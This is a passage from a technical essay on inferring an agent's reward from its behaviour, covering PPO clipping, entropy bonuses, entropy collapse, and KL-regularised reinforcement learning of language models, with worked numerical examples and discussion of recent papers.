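If an action has a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases in its probability once w exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding further decreases once w falls below 0.8. When an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the gradient so that training can correct the error. w can still move past these bounds, because a step that changes one action's probability also changes others through the network's shared weights.

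Clipping weakens the link between the size of an advantage and the change in the policy. If clipping strictly limited the probability ratio to 1.2, an action's log-probability could rise by at most log 1.2, or about 0.18, per batch. An action that starts at 1% would then need at least 22 batches to reach 50%, whether it was slightly better than the alternatives or far better. The more often updates reach this limit, the more an action's score depends on the number of batches rather than the sum of its advantages.

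Many implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so doubling every reward leaves the updates unchanged. As with automatic tuning in soft actor-critic, an observer can't infer β for such an agent without knowing the scale of its rewards.

### The fixed point with a one-step entropy bonus

PPO's objective usually includes αH(π), the policy's weighted entropy in the batch's states, but the returns it uses to estimate advantages don't include the entropy of later decisions.

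O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, worked out where a policy gradient with this bonus comes to rest. In each state, the update increases Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + αH while treating the action values as fixed. This is the single-decision problem whose solution is a softmax, so the policy can stop changing only when

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q^π(s,a)/α)

Q^π is the ordinary action value under the agent's own policy, not Q* or the soft action value. The fixed point is Cundy and Filan's self-consistent variant of the Boltzmann-rational policy, with β = 1/α.

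The difference between Q^π and Q* doesn't show up in the original two-room world because all the hall doors give the same reward. Suppose instead that one hall door gives a reward of 0.9 and the other three give 0.5, while A still gives 1. With α = 0.2, an agent at the fixed point takes the best hall door 71% of the time, so the hall is worth 0.785 to it.

| Policy, β = 5 or α = 0.2 | Value of door B | Takes A | Misfit to the fixed-point agent (nats) |
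|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point of the one-step bonus | 0.785 | 75% | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.900 | 62% | 0.03 |
| Soft-optimal | 0.968 | 54% | 0.09 |

The soft-optimal model is the worst of the three here, even though the agent's training objective contained an entropy bonus.

O'Donoghue and colleagues proved the result for policy gradients with a separate parameter for each state-action pair. It should carry over to PPO with exact, unnormalised advantages, because the policy doesn't change at a fixed point, so w stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. O'Donoghue and colleagues expect the relation to hold only approximately with a neural network, and how closely depends on the network.

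Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the one-step bonus "naive" and contrast it with a "proper" version that includes later entropy in the returns. In their analogy to mental effort, the one-step bonus counts the effort of the current decision but ignores how that decision changes the effort needed later. They tested both versions on Atari games in A2C, an actor-critic algorithm without PPO's clipping, and averaged three runs of 320 million frames each, with α = 0.01. The proper version scored as well as the naive one or possibly better, although they had tuned the settings only for the naive version. They didn't compare the agents' action probabilities. Since both versions play about equally well, an observer has to check an agent's code to find out which bonus it had.

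Even the reward and α together may not determine the fixed point. Suppose that at every step an agent can collect 0.1 and continue, or stop and get nothing more, with γ = 0.99 and α = 1. If it expects to stop soon, continuing is worth little, and at one fixed point it continues 56% of the time. If it almost never stops, continuing is worth nearly 10, and at another fixed point it continues more than 99.99% of the time. Both are stable, so the starting policy determines where training ends. In 2016, *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* introduced an algorithm that avoids this kind of ambiguity by choosing β separately in each state so that only one fixed point exists, but PPO has no such safeguard.

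Advantage normalisation changes the temperature at the fixed point. If the advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.5, PPO divides them by 0.5, and an entropy weight of 0.01 acts like one of 0.005 in the original reward units, so β is 200 instead of 100. The standard deviation also tends to shrink as the policy becomes sharper, which weakens the bonus further. In a problem with one state, two actions and no noise in the rewards, if α is below about 1.5, the policy keeps sharpening despite the bonus until the worse action no longer appears in the batches. In larger problems, noisy advantage estimates and differences between states usually keep the standard deviation well above zero.

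### How long the agent takes to reach the fixed point

Adding the one-step bonus to a natural policy gradient gives the update

log π_{t+1}(a|s) = (1 − ηα) log π_t(a|s) + η Q_t(s,a) + a constant for the state

The bonus makes the running total forget. Each update shrinks the contribution of every earlier action value by a factor of 1 − ηα, so values from more than a few times 1/(ηα) updates ago hardly matter. With constant action values and a uniform starting policy, the inverse temperature after T updates is

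β_T = [1 − (1 − ηα)^T] / α

The policy's inverse temperature starts out close to ηT and levels off at 1/α. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.1 and η = 1, an entropy bonus with α = 0.01 makes little difference at first.

| Updates | β without a bonus | Takes better action | β with α = 0.01 | Takes better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 73% | 9.6 | 72% |
| 50 | 50 | 99.3% | 39 | 98% |
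| 500 | 500 | ~100% | 99 | 99.995% |

An entropy bonus in the training configuration is therefore not enough reason to set β to 1/α. After ten updates, doing so would make β ten times too high. If the entropy in the training logs was still falling when training stopped, the agent probably hadn't reached the fixed point.

An agent can also be designed to average its past advantages. In *Policy as Data*, Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026) store estimated advantages from recent rounds of training, fit a network Z to their average and make the policy a softmax of Z/α_t. The temperature α_t is a permanent entropy weight plus a term that shrinks as 1/t. The permanent weight makes the temperature level off. Without it, dividing the average by α_t would give the running total again, and the policy would keep getting sharper.

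When the policy stops changing, the stored advantages all describe the same policy, so the version that learns ordinary values has the same fixed point as the one-step bonus. That version beat PPO on six of eight simulated robot tasks and eight of twelve Atari games. Such a policy can therefore perform well, but Peng and colleagues did not test how closely the trained agents matched the softmax of their true average advantages.

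For an ordinary PPO agent, an observer can get a reasonable likelihood by running the update above under each candidate reward, starting from a uniform policy and continuing for as long as the agent trained. The observer can fit η to the recorded behaviour. This takes more computation than solving for Q* once, but it accounts for early mistakes and unfinished training. The model is still rough because it omits clipping and the effects of shared weights.

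### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapse, the rapid loss of randomness in a policy during training, can happen well before an agent has found the best actions. For a natural policy gradient with small steps and no clipping, the change in entropy in a state is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a|s), A(s,a))

with actions drawn from the current policy. Entropy falls when the actions that the agent already prefers have the higher advantages. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions 80% of the time. If that action is better by 0.1, the covariance is 0.022, and an update with η = 1 lowers the entropy by about 0.022 nats. If the other action is better by 0.1, entropy rises by the same amount.

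In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a similar relation for ordinary policy gradients, where each action is also weighted by its probability. They credit Cui and colleagues (2025) with a related derivation for policies that have a separate score for each state and action. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues conclude that methods without clipping can lose entropy too, especially when the starting policy already favours the actions that the reward favours. PPO tends to lose entropy faster because it takes several steps on the same batch.

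When one action dominates, PPO's two clipping bounds have opposite effects on entropy. If the upper bound is a 20% increase in an action's probability, an action at 95% can never reach it, while an action at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. The upper bound therefore mostly limits increases for rare actions with positive advantages, which lowers entropy compared with training without it. The lower bound mostly limits further decreases for rare actions, which raises entropy.

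Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect by training language models on random rewards. A language model's action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and its state is the text so far. The researchers trained on primary-school maths problems using GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. A coin toss decided each answer's reward, so there was nothing to learn. With both clipping bounds at 0.2, entropy still fell, meaning the model became more decisive. Under a softmax likelihood, this growing decisiveness would have counted as evidence of preferences.

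They also tested single updates with real rewards. After one shared update, they made four copies of the model and its optimiser state, then updated each copy on the same next batch with a different combination of bounds. The lower bound raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015 nats. These changes are tiny, but training repeats them many times.

In longer runs, Park and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters under 15 combinations of the two bounds. The choice of bounds raised or lowered entropy. Entropy had no clear relation to the model's average accuracy over 32 attempts, but it was strongly associated with the chance of getting at least one of the 32 right. Two agents with similar average performance can therefore need different values of β because of a setting unrelated to their goal.

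Petrenko and colleagues describe clipping more as a limit on how fast entropy can change. They prove that if every ratio stays within the bounds, the new entropy is at least 1 − c_low and at most 1 + c_high times the old. With both bounds at 0.2, the entropy of a choice between four actions could still fall from its maximum of 1.39 nats to 0.01 in 23 batches. Their result is compatible with Park and colleagues' result, which concerns the direction of the change rather than its speed. Both results support making the upper bound looser than the lower one. Petrenko and colleagues found that bounds of 0.2 below and 0.28 above stabilised entropy in their experiments.

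They also traced some of the loss of entropy to rounding. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, and exponentiating the rounded values makes the ratio w too large on average. The ratio then reaches its upper bound too early and its lower bound too late, which reduces entropy.

Researchers disagree more about whether learning requires collapse. According to Park and colleagues, Cui and colleagues see a trade-off between entropy and performance. Park and colleagues argue that this kind of training doesn't inherently reduce exploration, since removing the upper bound improved exploration in their tests. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing it raised the average chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed (38.0% against 38.2%). Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with more entropy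 throughout training tended to reach higher test accuracy, and that entropy at the very end mattered much less. This correlation doesn't show that entropy caused the higher accuracy, but it is evidence against treating low final entropy as a sign of a well-trained agent.

### What carries over to control tasks

The covariance formula doesn't depend on language, so it should also describe game-playing agents and simulated robots with discrete actions, at least roughly. The direction of the clipping effect is less general. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model gave one token a probability of at least 99% in 63% of the states it visited, and this share rose to 86% during training. By contrast, a control agent usually starts with random weights and a nearly uniform policy.

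Park and colleagues also tested a language model with random weights. Its updates almost never reached the usual bounds of 0.2, and even with bounds of 0.02, random rewards changed its entropy by less than 0.0001 over all of training. So clipping probably has little systematic effect on a control agent's entropy early in training, but may start to lower it once the agent has settled on favourite actions. Park and colleagues' proof for ordinary policy gradients gives a rough idea of when this might happen. With four actions, bounds of 0.2 and small steps, it guarantees the two opposite effects in a state where the favourite action has a probability of at least 92%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effects could begin earlier.

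Continuous control needs a separate analysis because a Gaussian policy has no single dominant action. Many PPO implementations learn one standard deviation for each action dimension and use it in every state. The agent is therefore equally random in every state, whereas a softmax would be narrower in states where value falls off steeply around the best action. A softmax with one β fits such an agent poorly, for much the same reason as with an epsilon-greedy agent.

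In any of these agents, early collapse can preserve a mistake, because ordinary policy-gradient updates become very small when a policy is nearly deterministic. Suppose an agent has come to take the worse of two actions 99.9% of the time, perhaps because that action was better when the agent's later play was still poor. By the formula for x above, the agent would need about 50 times as many updates to return to 50% as an agent starting at 50% would need to choose the better action 94% of the time. If training stops before the agent recovers, its final policy gives strong but false evidence about the reward under any likelihood that treats each choice as an independent sample. An observer can sometimes spot this problem by checking the training logs for a fall in entropy before the agent's performance had improved much.

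### Inferring the goal from saved checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a policy during training. An observer who has them can model how the policy changed, without assuming that the agent ever became optimal. Under a natural policy gradient, the log-odds between two actions change at each update by

ΔL_t = η [Q_t(s,a) − Q_t(s,b)]

where Q_t is the ordinary action value under the policy before the update. If the changes also contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the likelihood of a candidate reward R is

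log P(updates | R) = −Σ (ΔL_t − η [Q_t(s,a) − Q_t(s,b)])² / (2σ²) + a constant

The sum is over updates, states and pairs of actions, where b is a fixed reference action in each state. Schulman and colleagues describe the natural gradient in almost the same way, as a least-squares fit of changes in log-probability to advantages. For an agent with a one-step entropy bonus, the prediction for ΔL_t also includes −ηα times the current log-odds.

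In the hall with a door that gives a reward of 1.2, the agent took B only 30% of the time after five updates, which made A look better. The sixth update raised this to 34%, a change of 0.19 in log-odds. Under the agent's current policy, B is worth 0.19 more than A, and the formula recovers exactly this difference with η = 1. The early deficit cancels because it is the same in both checkpoints.

This likelihood is also easier to compute than most, because the observer can evaluate a known policy for each candidate reward without solving for an optimal one. Q_t is linear in the reward, so the best-fitting reward can be found by linear regression. An unknown η only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

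Several checkpoints can test the model as well as fit it. A suitable reward can fit a single exact update perfectly, just as it can fit a final policy perfectly. More than one reward fits the update, but they all give any policy the same advantages, so they all predict the same next update. If that prediction fails, either the agent didn't learn by a natural policy gradient or its reward changed during training.

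Ramponi and colleagues proposed a related method in 2020. It assumes that a learner's parameters move along the gradient of its expected reward, and it searches for a reward that would explain the observed changes. For an ordinary policy gradient, predictions of these changes have to include the factors d(s) and π(a|s), since the agent learns more slowly in states it rarely visits.

PPO complicates this method in several ways. Its optimiser carries momentum from earlier batches, so part of a change may reflect old advantages, and shared weights spread changes to states that weren't in the batch. When a change is close to a clipping bound, the observer can infer only that the advantage was at least large enough to reach the bound. Checkpoints may also be thousands of updates apart. The total change between them then depends on the values of intermediate policies that weren't saved, which the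 observer can only approximate, for example by averaging the values of the two checkpoints.

These problems make it important to test the inferred reward on held-out updates. The observer can fit the reward to most of the checkpoints, use it to predict the remaining updates, and compare the error with that of a model that predicts no change. If the fitted reward does no better, the checkpoints are too far apart or the update model is wrong, and there is little reason to trust the inferred reward.

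## Language models trained with a penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model that already writes fluently. They often keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and penalise the trained model for moving away from the copy. For a prompt x, training then tries to maximise

E_π[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where y is a complete response and λ is the KL penalty weight. The reward r may come from a program that checks answers, or from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. If each response counts as one action, this is a problem with a single decision. Its solution is again a softmax, but one that starts from the reference model instead of from uniform choice.

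### Why the likelihood needs a reference term

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into an entropy bonus and a second term:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

The objective is therefore reward plus weighted entropy, with λ as the entropy weight and r + λ log π_ref as the reward. Putting this reward into the softmax for a single decision gives

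π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward multiplies the odds between two responses, but the odds start from whatever they were under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives its usual answer to a question 90% of the time and a better answer 10% of the time. The usual answer has a reward of 0, the better one has a reward of 1, and λ = 0.5. The reward multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 10% to about 45%.

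| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0 | 90% | 54.9% | −0.49 |
| Better | 1 | 10% | 45.1% | 1.51 |

The trained model is at its optimum and still gives the worse answer more often. An observer who assumed a plain softmax would infer that the better answer is worth λ log(54.9/45.1), or about 0.20λ, less than the worse one. The log-ratios in the last column differ by 2.00, the true difference in reward divided by λ.

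With more data, the plain softmax favours the wrong reward more strongly. Suppose the observer is choosing between the true reward and one that swaps the values of the two answers, and sees 45 better answers and 55 usual ones. A plain softmax with β = 2 gives odds of e²⁰, about 500 million to 1, in favour of the wrong reward. Including the reference term changes the odds to about e¹²¹ to 1 in favour of the true reward.

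The reference term also changes how the number of later choices affects behaviour. In the two-room world, a soft-optimal agent with α = 0.2 took door B 71% of the time because the hall offered four doors. If a KL penalty of the same weight replaces the entropy bonus, and the reference policy picks a door at random in each room, the hall is worth 0.2 × log(4 × ¼ × exp(0.9/0.2)) = 0.9, with no bonus for its extra doors. The agent then takes A 62% of the time. Similarly, an opening phrase in a language model doesn't gain probability just because many different sentences could follow it.

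### What the optimum looks like when λ is small

When a program marks each response right (1) or wrong (0), the optimum has a simple form. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the reference model is right with probability A, the optimal model is right with probability

A exp(1/λ) / (1 − A + A exp(1/λ))

With A = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, this gives the 45% from the example. Reaching 90% would require λ = 0.23, or λ = 0.45 if the reference model were already right half the time. The same λ can therefore produce very different behaviour on easy and hard questions.

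As λ goes to zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its incorrect responses removed. The correct responses keep their relative probabilities. If the reference model produces one correct proof a thousand times as often as another, the optimum does too at every λ, and an observer learns nothing about the reward from the difference.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that with weak penalties or equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum itself tends to put most of its probability on a few responses. They therefore dispute the usual explanation for why trained models repeat themselves, which is that the direction of the KL divergence in the objective makes training settle on a few responses. When the reward isn't binary, small differences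 in reward also concentrate the optimum on a few responses. With λ = 0.005, a response that scores 0.05 more than another has its odds relative to the other multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

On this account, a model that keeps giving the same answer may fit the reference-tilted likelihood perfectly. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimum covers all the high-reward responses, and they report more varied output from both language models and models that generate molecules. These results support their point that the target matters, but they don't show how close ordinary training gets to its own target.

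### Evidence that training stops short of the optimum

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ARMOR* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a penalty weight of 0.001. With this weight and rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal model's odds of a right answer are e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the reference model's, as Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. That model would practically never fail a training question that the reference model gets right even once in a million tries. An observer who used the nominal λ would give each wrong answer a probability of around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a single mistake would outweigh any other evidence about the reward.

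Jia and colleagues also trained the language model Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three combinations of reward scale and penalty. The difference in reward between right and wrong answers, divided by λ, was 5,000, 2,000 or 200. Even a ratio of 200 is enough to remove almost all wrong answers at the optimum, so three fully trained models should have performed about equally well. But accuracy levelled off sooner with larger ratios, and the run with a ratio of 200 learned slowly and finished with lower accuracy. In these runs, λ and the reward scale affected the course of training, and they would not reliably indicate the final model's temperature.

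Success over several attempts can also show that a model hasn't reached the optimum. With right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal model has a higher chance than the reference model of answering each training prompt correctly, so it must also have a higher chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts. Yet *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes frequent declines in multi-attempt success while single-attempt accuracy improves, and Dymetman notes that multi-attempt success sometimes falls below the original model's. Poor generalisation could explain this on questions outside the training set. If it also happens on training questions, the model can't be at the optimum.

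Standard GRPO divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, so it does not optimise exactly the objective above, although Dymetman describes it as doing so. The division weakens the penalty as the model sharpens, just as advantage normalisation weakens PPO's entropy bonus. For a question that the reference model gets right half the time, a penalty weight below about 1.5 can't stop the sharpening, and typical weights are far smaller.

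### How a few answers crowd out the rest

A model can collapse because its network can't represent the optimum. Dymetman showed this using the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, where each token is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the sequences. The reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. In the trained model, the third token can depend only on the second, so it can't directly copy the first. Dymetman trained this model with different penalties, calculating the objective and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

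| λ | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives 49% of its probability to the six right sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The trained model can't produce those six reliably without also producing wrong ones. When λ is small, the objective weights correctness so much more heavily than closeness to the reference that the trained model stops producing the six. It could have come considerably closer to the filtered model, but only by producing wrong sequences more often.

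Repeating one token is an easy way to be correct in this setting, and a real network is far more flexible than the model used here. But Dymetman also tried a model that can represent the filtered distribution exactly, and gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed when λ was small. So the path that training takes can also cause collapse.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path for a policy with a separate score for each outcome. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

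p_i A_i − p_j A_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and A its advantage. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gains faster. Suppose a model gives one right answer 20% of the time, another right answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Following this equation until the wrong answer falls to 1% leaves the right answers at about 92.5% and 6.5%. Their odds have grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, while the filtered model would have kept them at 2 to 1. An observer using the reference term would read this as a difference in reward of about 2 units of λ, though the rewards are equal.

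Sinha and colleagues' equation does not support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm. A natural policy gradient multiplies the probabilities of both right answers by the same factor, so their odds stay at 2 to 1. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, although a small penalty may have too little effect to matter.

Sinha and colleagues did find severe concentration in their experiments. In one set of tasks, a language model has to produce causal graphs, three-dimensional structures or logical rules that fit some observations, and the complete list of valid answers is known. After GRPO training with a KL penalty, the model's samples covered 16%, 32% and 9.5% of the valid answers in the three tasks. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often its answer appeared in the group, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and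 61%, so the network could evidently represent many more answers than it produced after ordinary GRPO. But low coverage alone can't show that GRPO missed its optimum, because valid answers that are rare under the reference model would also be rare at the optimum. The modified method also has a different target distribution, in which probability is proportional to reward when there is no penalty, so it needs its own likelihood.

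A smaller test by the same researchers is easier to interpret. An agent on a grid could finish at either of two places with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A soft-optimal agent would finish at the first place five times as often as at the second. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus finished at the first place nearly 100% of the time, even though it had found both places early in training.

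The direction of the KL divergence does not by itself cause collapse. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study a model made of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. They prove that minimising the KL divergence in the same direction, from the model to a target containing both, recovers the right share of each when the model can represent the target. The result is for an idealised mixture, but it suggests looking for the cause of collapse in the target, the network and the path of training.

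Measurements of KL divergence can't easily separate these causes. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its accuracy on a maths competition peaked, then continued training with a penalty, using that checkpoint as the reference. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed a fall in accuracy, while a weight of 1 prevented the fall but stopped further improvement. After 100 more steps, larger weights had greatly reduced KL(π‖π_ref), the quantity in the penalty. They had a much weaker effect on KL(π_ref‖π), which is large when the model no longer gives responses that the reference gives.

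Huang and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as collapse onto a narrow set of solutions. But an exact optimum can produce the same asymmetry by making only wrong answers less likely. For example, if the reference model is right half the time and λ = 0.1, KL(π*‖π_ref) is 0.69 nats and KL(π_ref‖π*) is 4.3 nats. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring the divergence among right answers only, because the optimum keeps those answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

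When a model has settled on one of several equally good answers, repeated samples add little evidence about its goal, as with the Gaussian robot that always passed an obstacle on the right. An observer can check for this by scoring other correct answers with both the trained model and the reference model. If their log-ratios are far below that of the usual answer, the difference probably comes from training dynamics, and the observer should count repeated samples of the usual answer as one observation.

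### Training without a penalty or with a moving reference

Some developers drop the penalty. DAPO, the method Huang and colleagues start from, is a version of GRPO without it. For right-or-wrong rewards, the objective then has no unique optimum, because every mixture of right answers earns the full reward. Dymetman points out that a model that always gives one memorised correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all the variety of the original.

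The starting model still matters, because training changes it gradually. With one decision per response, T updates of a natural policy gradient with step size η give

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(ηT r(x,y))

This is the reference-tilted formula with ηT in place of 1/λ. In the two-answer example, a model trained without a penalty until ηT = 2 would give the better answer 45% of the time, the same as the optimum with λ = 0.5. The observer should therefore use the starting checkpoint as the reference and estimate the scale, which depends on how long training lasted. Clipping and entropy collapse make this formula approximate, as they do for other policy-gradient agents.

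Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model, which Huang and colleagues' own method also allows. If training reached the optimum each time, n rounds would multiply the original reference by exp(nr/λ). In the example, a second round would raise the better answer from 45% to 86%. After two rounds, an observer who compared the final model with the latest reference would recover the reward divided by λ, but one who compared it with the original model would infer a reward twice as large. The observer therefore needs to know which checkpoint served as the reference and when.

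### Reading the reward from the log-ratio

Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

λ log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − λ log Z(x)

The left side is often called the implicit reward. It differs from the true reward only by a constant for each prompt, so it can be used to compare responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts. An unrestricted reward can fit almost any policy perfectly, so testing the likelihood requires a model whose training reward is known.

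Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, ran such a test. They started from Llama-2-7B, used five reward models as the known rewards, and assumed that each trained model was the exact optimum. To recover a reward, they trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also held four responses from the original model to the same prompt. The best possible network gives each response a score equal to its log-ratio plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The method needs only samples, so an observer can use it without access to log-probabilities.

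The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models (the abstract's 0.89 is the highest). In 84% to 88% of pairs, both rewards were higher for the same response. This is good evidence that training raised the probability of high-reward responses relative to the original model, but weaker evidence for the exponential form, since any increasing function of the reward would give the same ranking. The ordinary correlations, between 0.86 and 0.91, suggest a roughly linear relation between reward and log-ratio, but they don't test whether its slope is 1/λ.

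Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards and compared them with the models they were trying to explain.

| Model | KL divergence to the target model | True reward | Wins against the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the target's responses | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
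| Target model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

The new model achieved 94% of the target's gain in true reward. Its KL divergence was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the original model, so retraining removed only about half of the difference. The retrained model therefore pursued nearly the same reward as the target without closely matching its policy. This result is encouraging for an observer who wants to know the goal, but it is weaker evidence about whether the likelihood predicts individual responses.

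Implicit rewards can also depend too much on wording. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained six language models in two ways on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One version computed the reward from the log-ratio, and the other from an extra output attached to the network's internal representation. The log-ratio version was usually less accurate at ranking new responses of the same kind and paraphrased or translated ones, but it did about as well or better on maths and code.

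Razin and colleagues explain that training raises a response's probability by raising the probabilities of its particular tokens, which may not help a paraphrase with different tokens and may even lower its log-ratio. At an exact optimum, two paraphrases with the same reward would have the same log-ratio. An observer can therefore compute the log-ratios of several paraphrases of each response and use their spread as a rough estimate of the error in the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues trained on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures don't apply directly here, but reinforcement learning also changes token probabilities.

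A model's log-ratios can show a clear preference that never appears in its output. In one experiment, a model with a billion parameters was trained to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, over invalid routes. Its log-ratios favored the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, yet it never generated a valid one. A log-ratio measures only the relative change in a route's probability. If training raises the probability of a valid route from 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the log-ratio is about 5 nats, but someone who only samples from the model will almost certainly never see the route.

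A log-ratio can look like a sensible reward even when the model wasn't trained by reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained models only to imitate example responses, then used the log-ratio between the finished model and a checkpoint from halfway through training as a reward for each token. In one maths answer where they had changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward. Further training on these rewards improved the models' instruction following. The log-ratio reflected what the models had learned from the examples.

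### A value model without a reference term

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, fitted a softmax to a language model's actions without comparing it with a reference. Following Arghal and colleagues' set-up, they had GPT-OSS-20B move through a text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The data covered 3,194 decisions, each with four possible moves. Their value model assigned a number to each position, calculated from the language model's internal activations, and predicted moves with

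P(a|s) ∝ exp(βg(s′))

where g(s′) is the value of the position that the move leads to and β is 1. They chose g to make the observed moves as likely as possible.

In positions held out from the fitting, this model's most probable move matched the language model's actual move 29.2% of the time when the language model had to answer immediately, and 45.2% when it reasoned first. Random guessing would score 25%, but that is a weak baseline for the immediate answers. They strongly favoured some moves, so always guessing the most common one would score above 25%.

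The poor predictions don't seem to come from the activations or the form of the value model. In a separate four-room maze, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the language model's moves, with 45.4% accuracy, and then to optimal moves, with 96.0% accuracy. A softmax over position values can thus describe good play in such a maze, but it describes this agent's play badly. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, since the language model sampled its output at random and no model can predict every random choice. The scores also measure only whether the top prediction was right, so they can't show whether the softmax gave sensible probabilities to the other moves or whether another noise model would have done better.

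Much of the randomness comes from the reasoning text. When Okcu and colleagues combined one maze position with reasoning written for another, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% to its original move. In a likelihood computed only from positions and moves, all of this variation appears as noise.

The reference-tilted formula can handle reasoning without modelling every sentence of it. Let z be the reasoning text and suppose the reward depends only on the final action a. Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to that action gives

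π*(a|x) = Σ_z π_ref(z,a|x) exp(r(x,a)/λ) / Z(x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/λ) / Z(x)

The reference term is now the share of runs in which the reference model chooses action a after its own reasoning. An observer can estimate it by running that model many times on the same prompt. In a maze with several moves, r(x,a) has to include the value of the position the action leads to.

Okcu and colleagues' agent shows why the reference term could matter. In decisions where the agent eventually moved right, it gave that move an average probability of 66% before any reasoning. In decisions where it eventually moved up or down, the average for those moves was only 14%. Some of this difference may reflect knowledge of the maze, and some may be a habit from earlier training. A value model without a reference term can reproduce such a habit only by assigning higher values to positions further right, so an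 observer would mistake the habit for part of the agent's goal.

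## Estimating the temperature

An agent's behaviour depends only on the product of β and its reward function, so no amount of behavioural data is enough to determine β. In the two-room world, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5 takes door A 62% of the time when A gives a reward of 1 and the hall doors give 0.9. An agent with β = 0.5 and rewards of 10 and 9 does the same. Soft-optimal agents have the same ambiguity, because multiplying the rewards and α by the same number also multiplies every soft action value by it, which leaves Q_soft/α unchanged.

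In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study this problem in two-player games and point out that a careful player in a low-stakes game looks the same as a careless player in a high-stakes one. Changing the environment doesn't distinguish the two, because if β = 5 and a reward function R fit the agent's behaviour in every environment, so do β = 0.5 and 10R. Cao and colleagues could recover a reward up to a constant from two environments only because they assumed α was known.

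### Fixing the scale of the reward

An observer of a trained agent can fix the scale in several ways:

- **The training reward.** An observer who knows it can measure β in its units, after undoing any scaling or normalisation that the training code applied.
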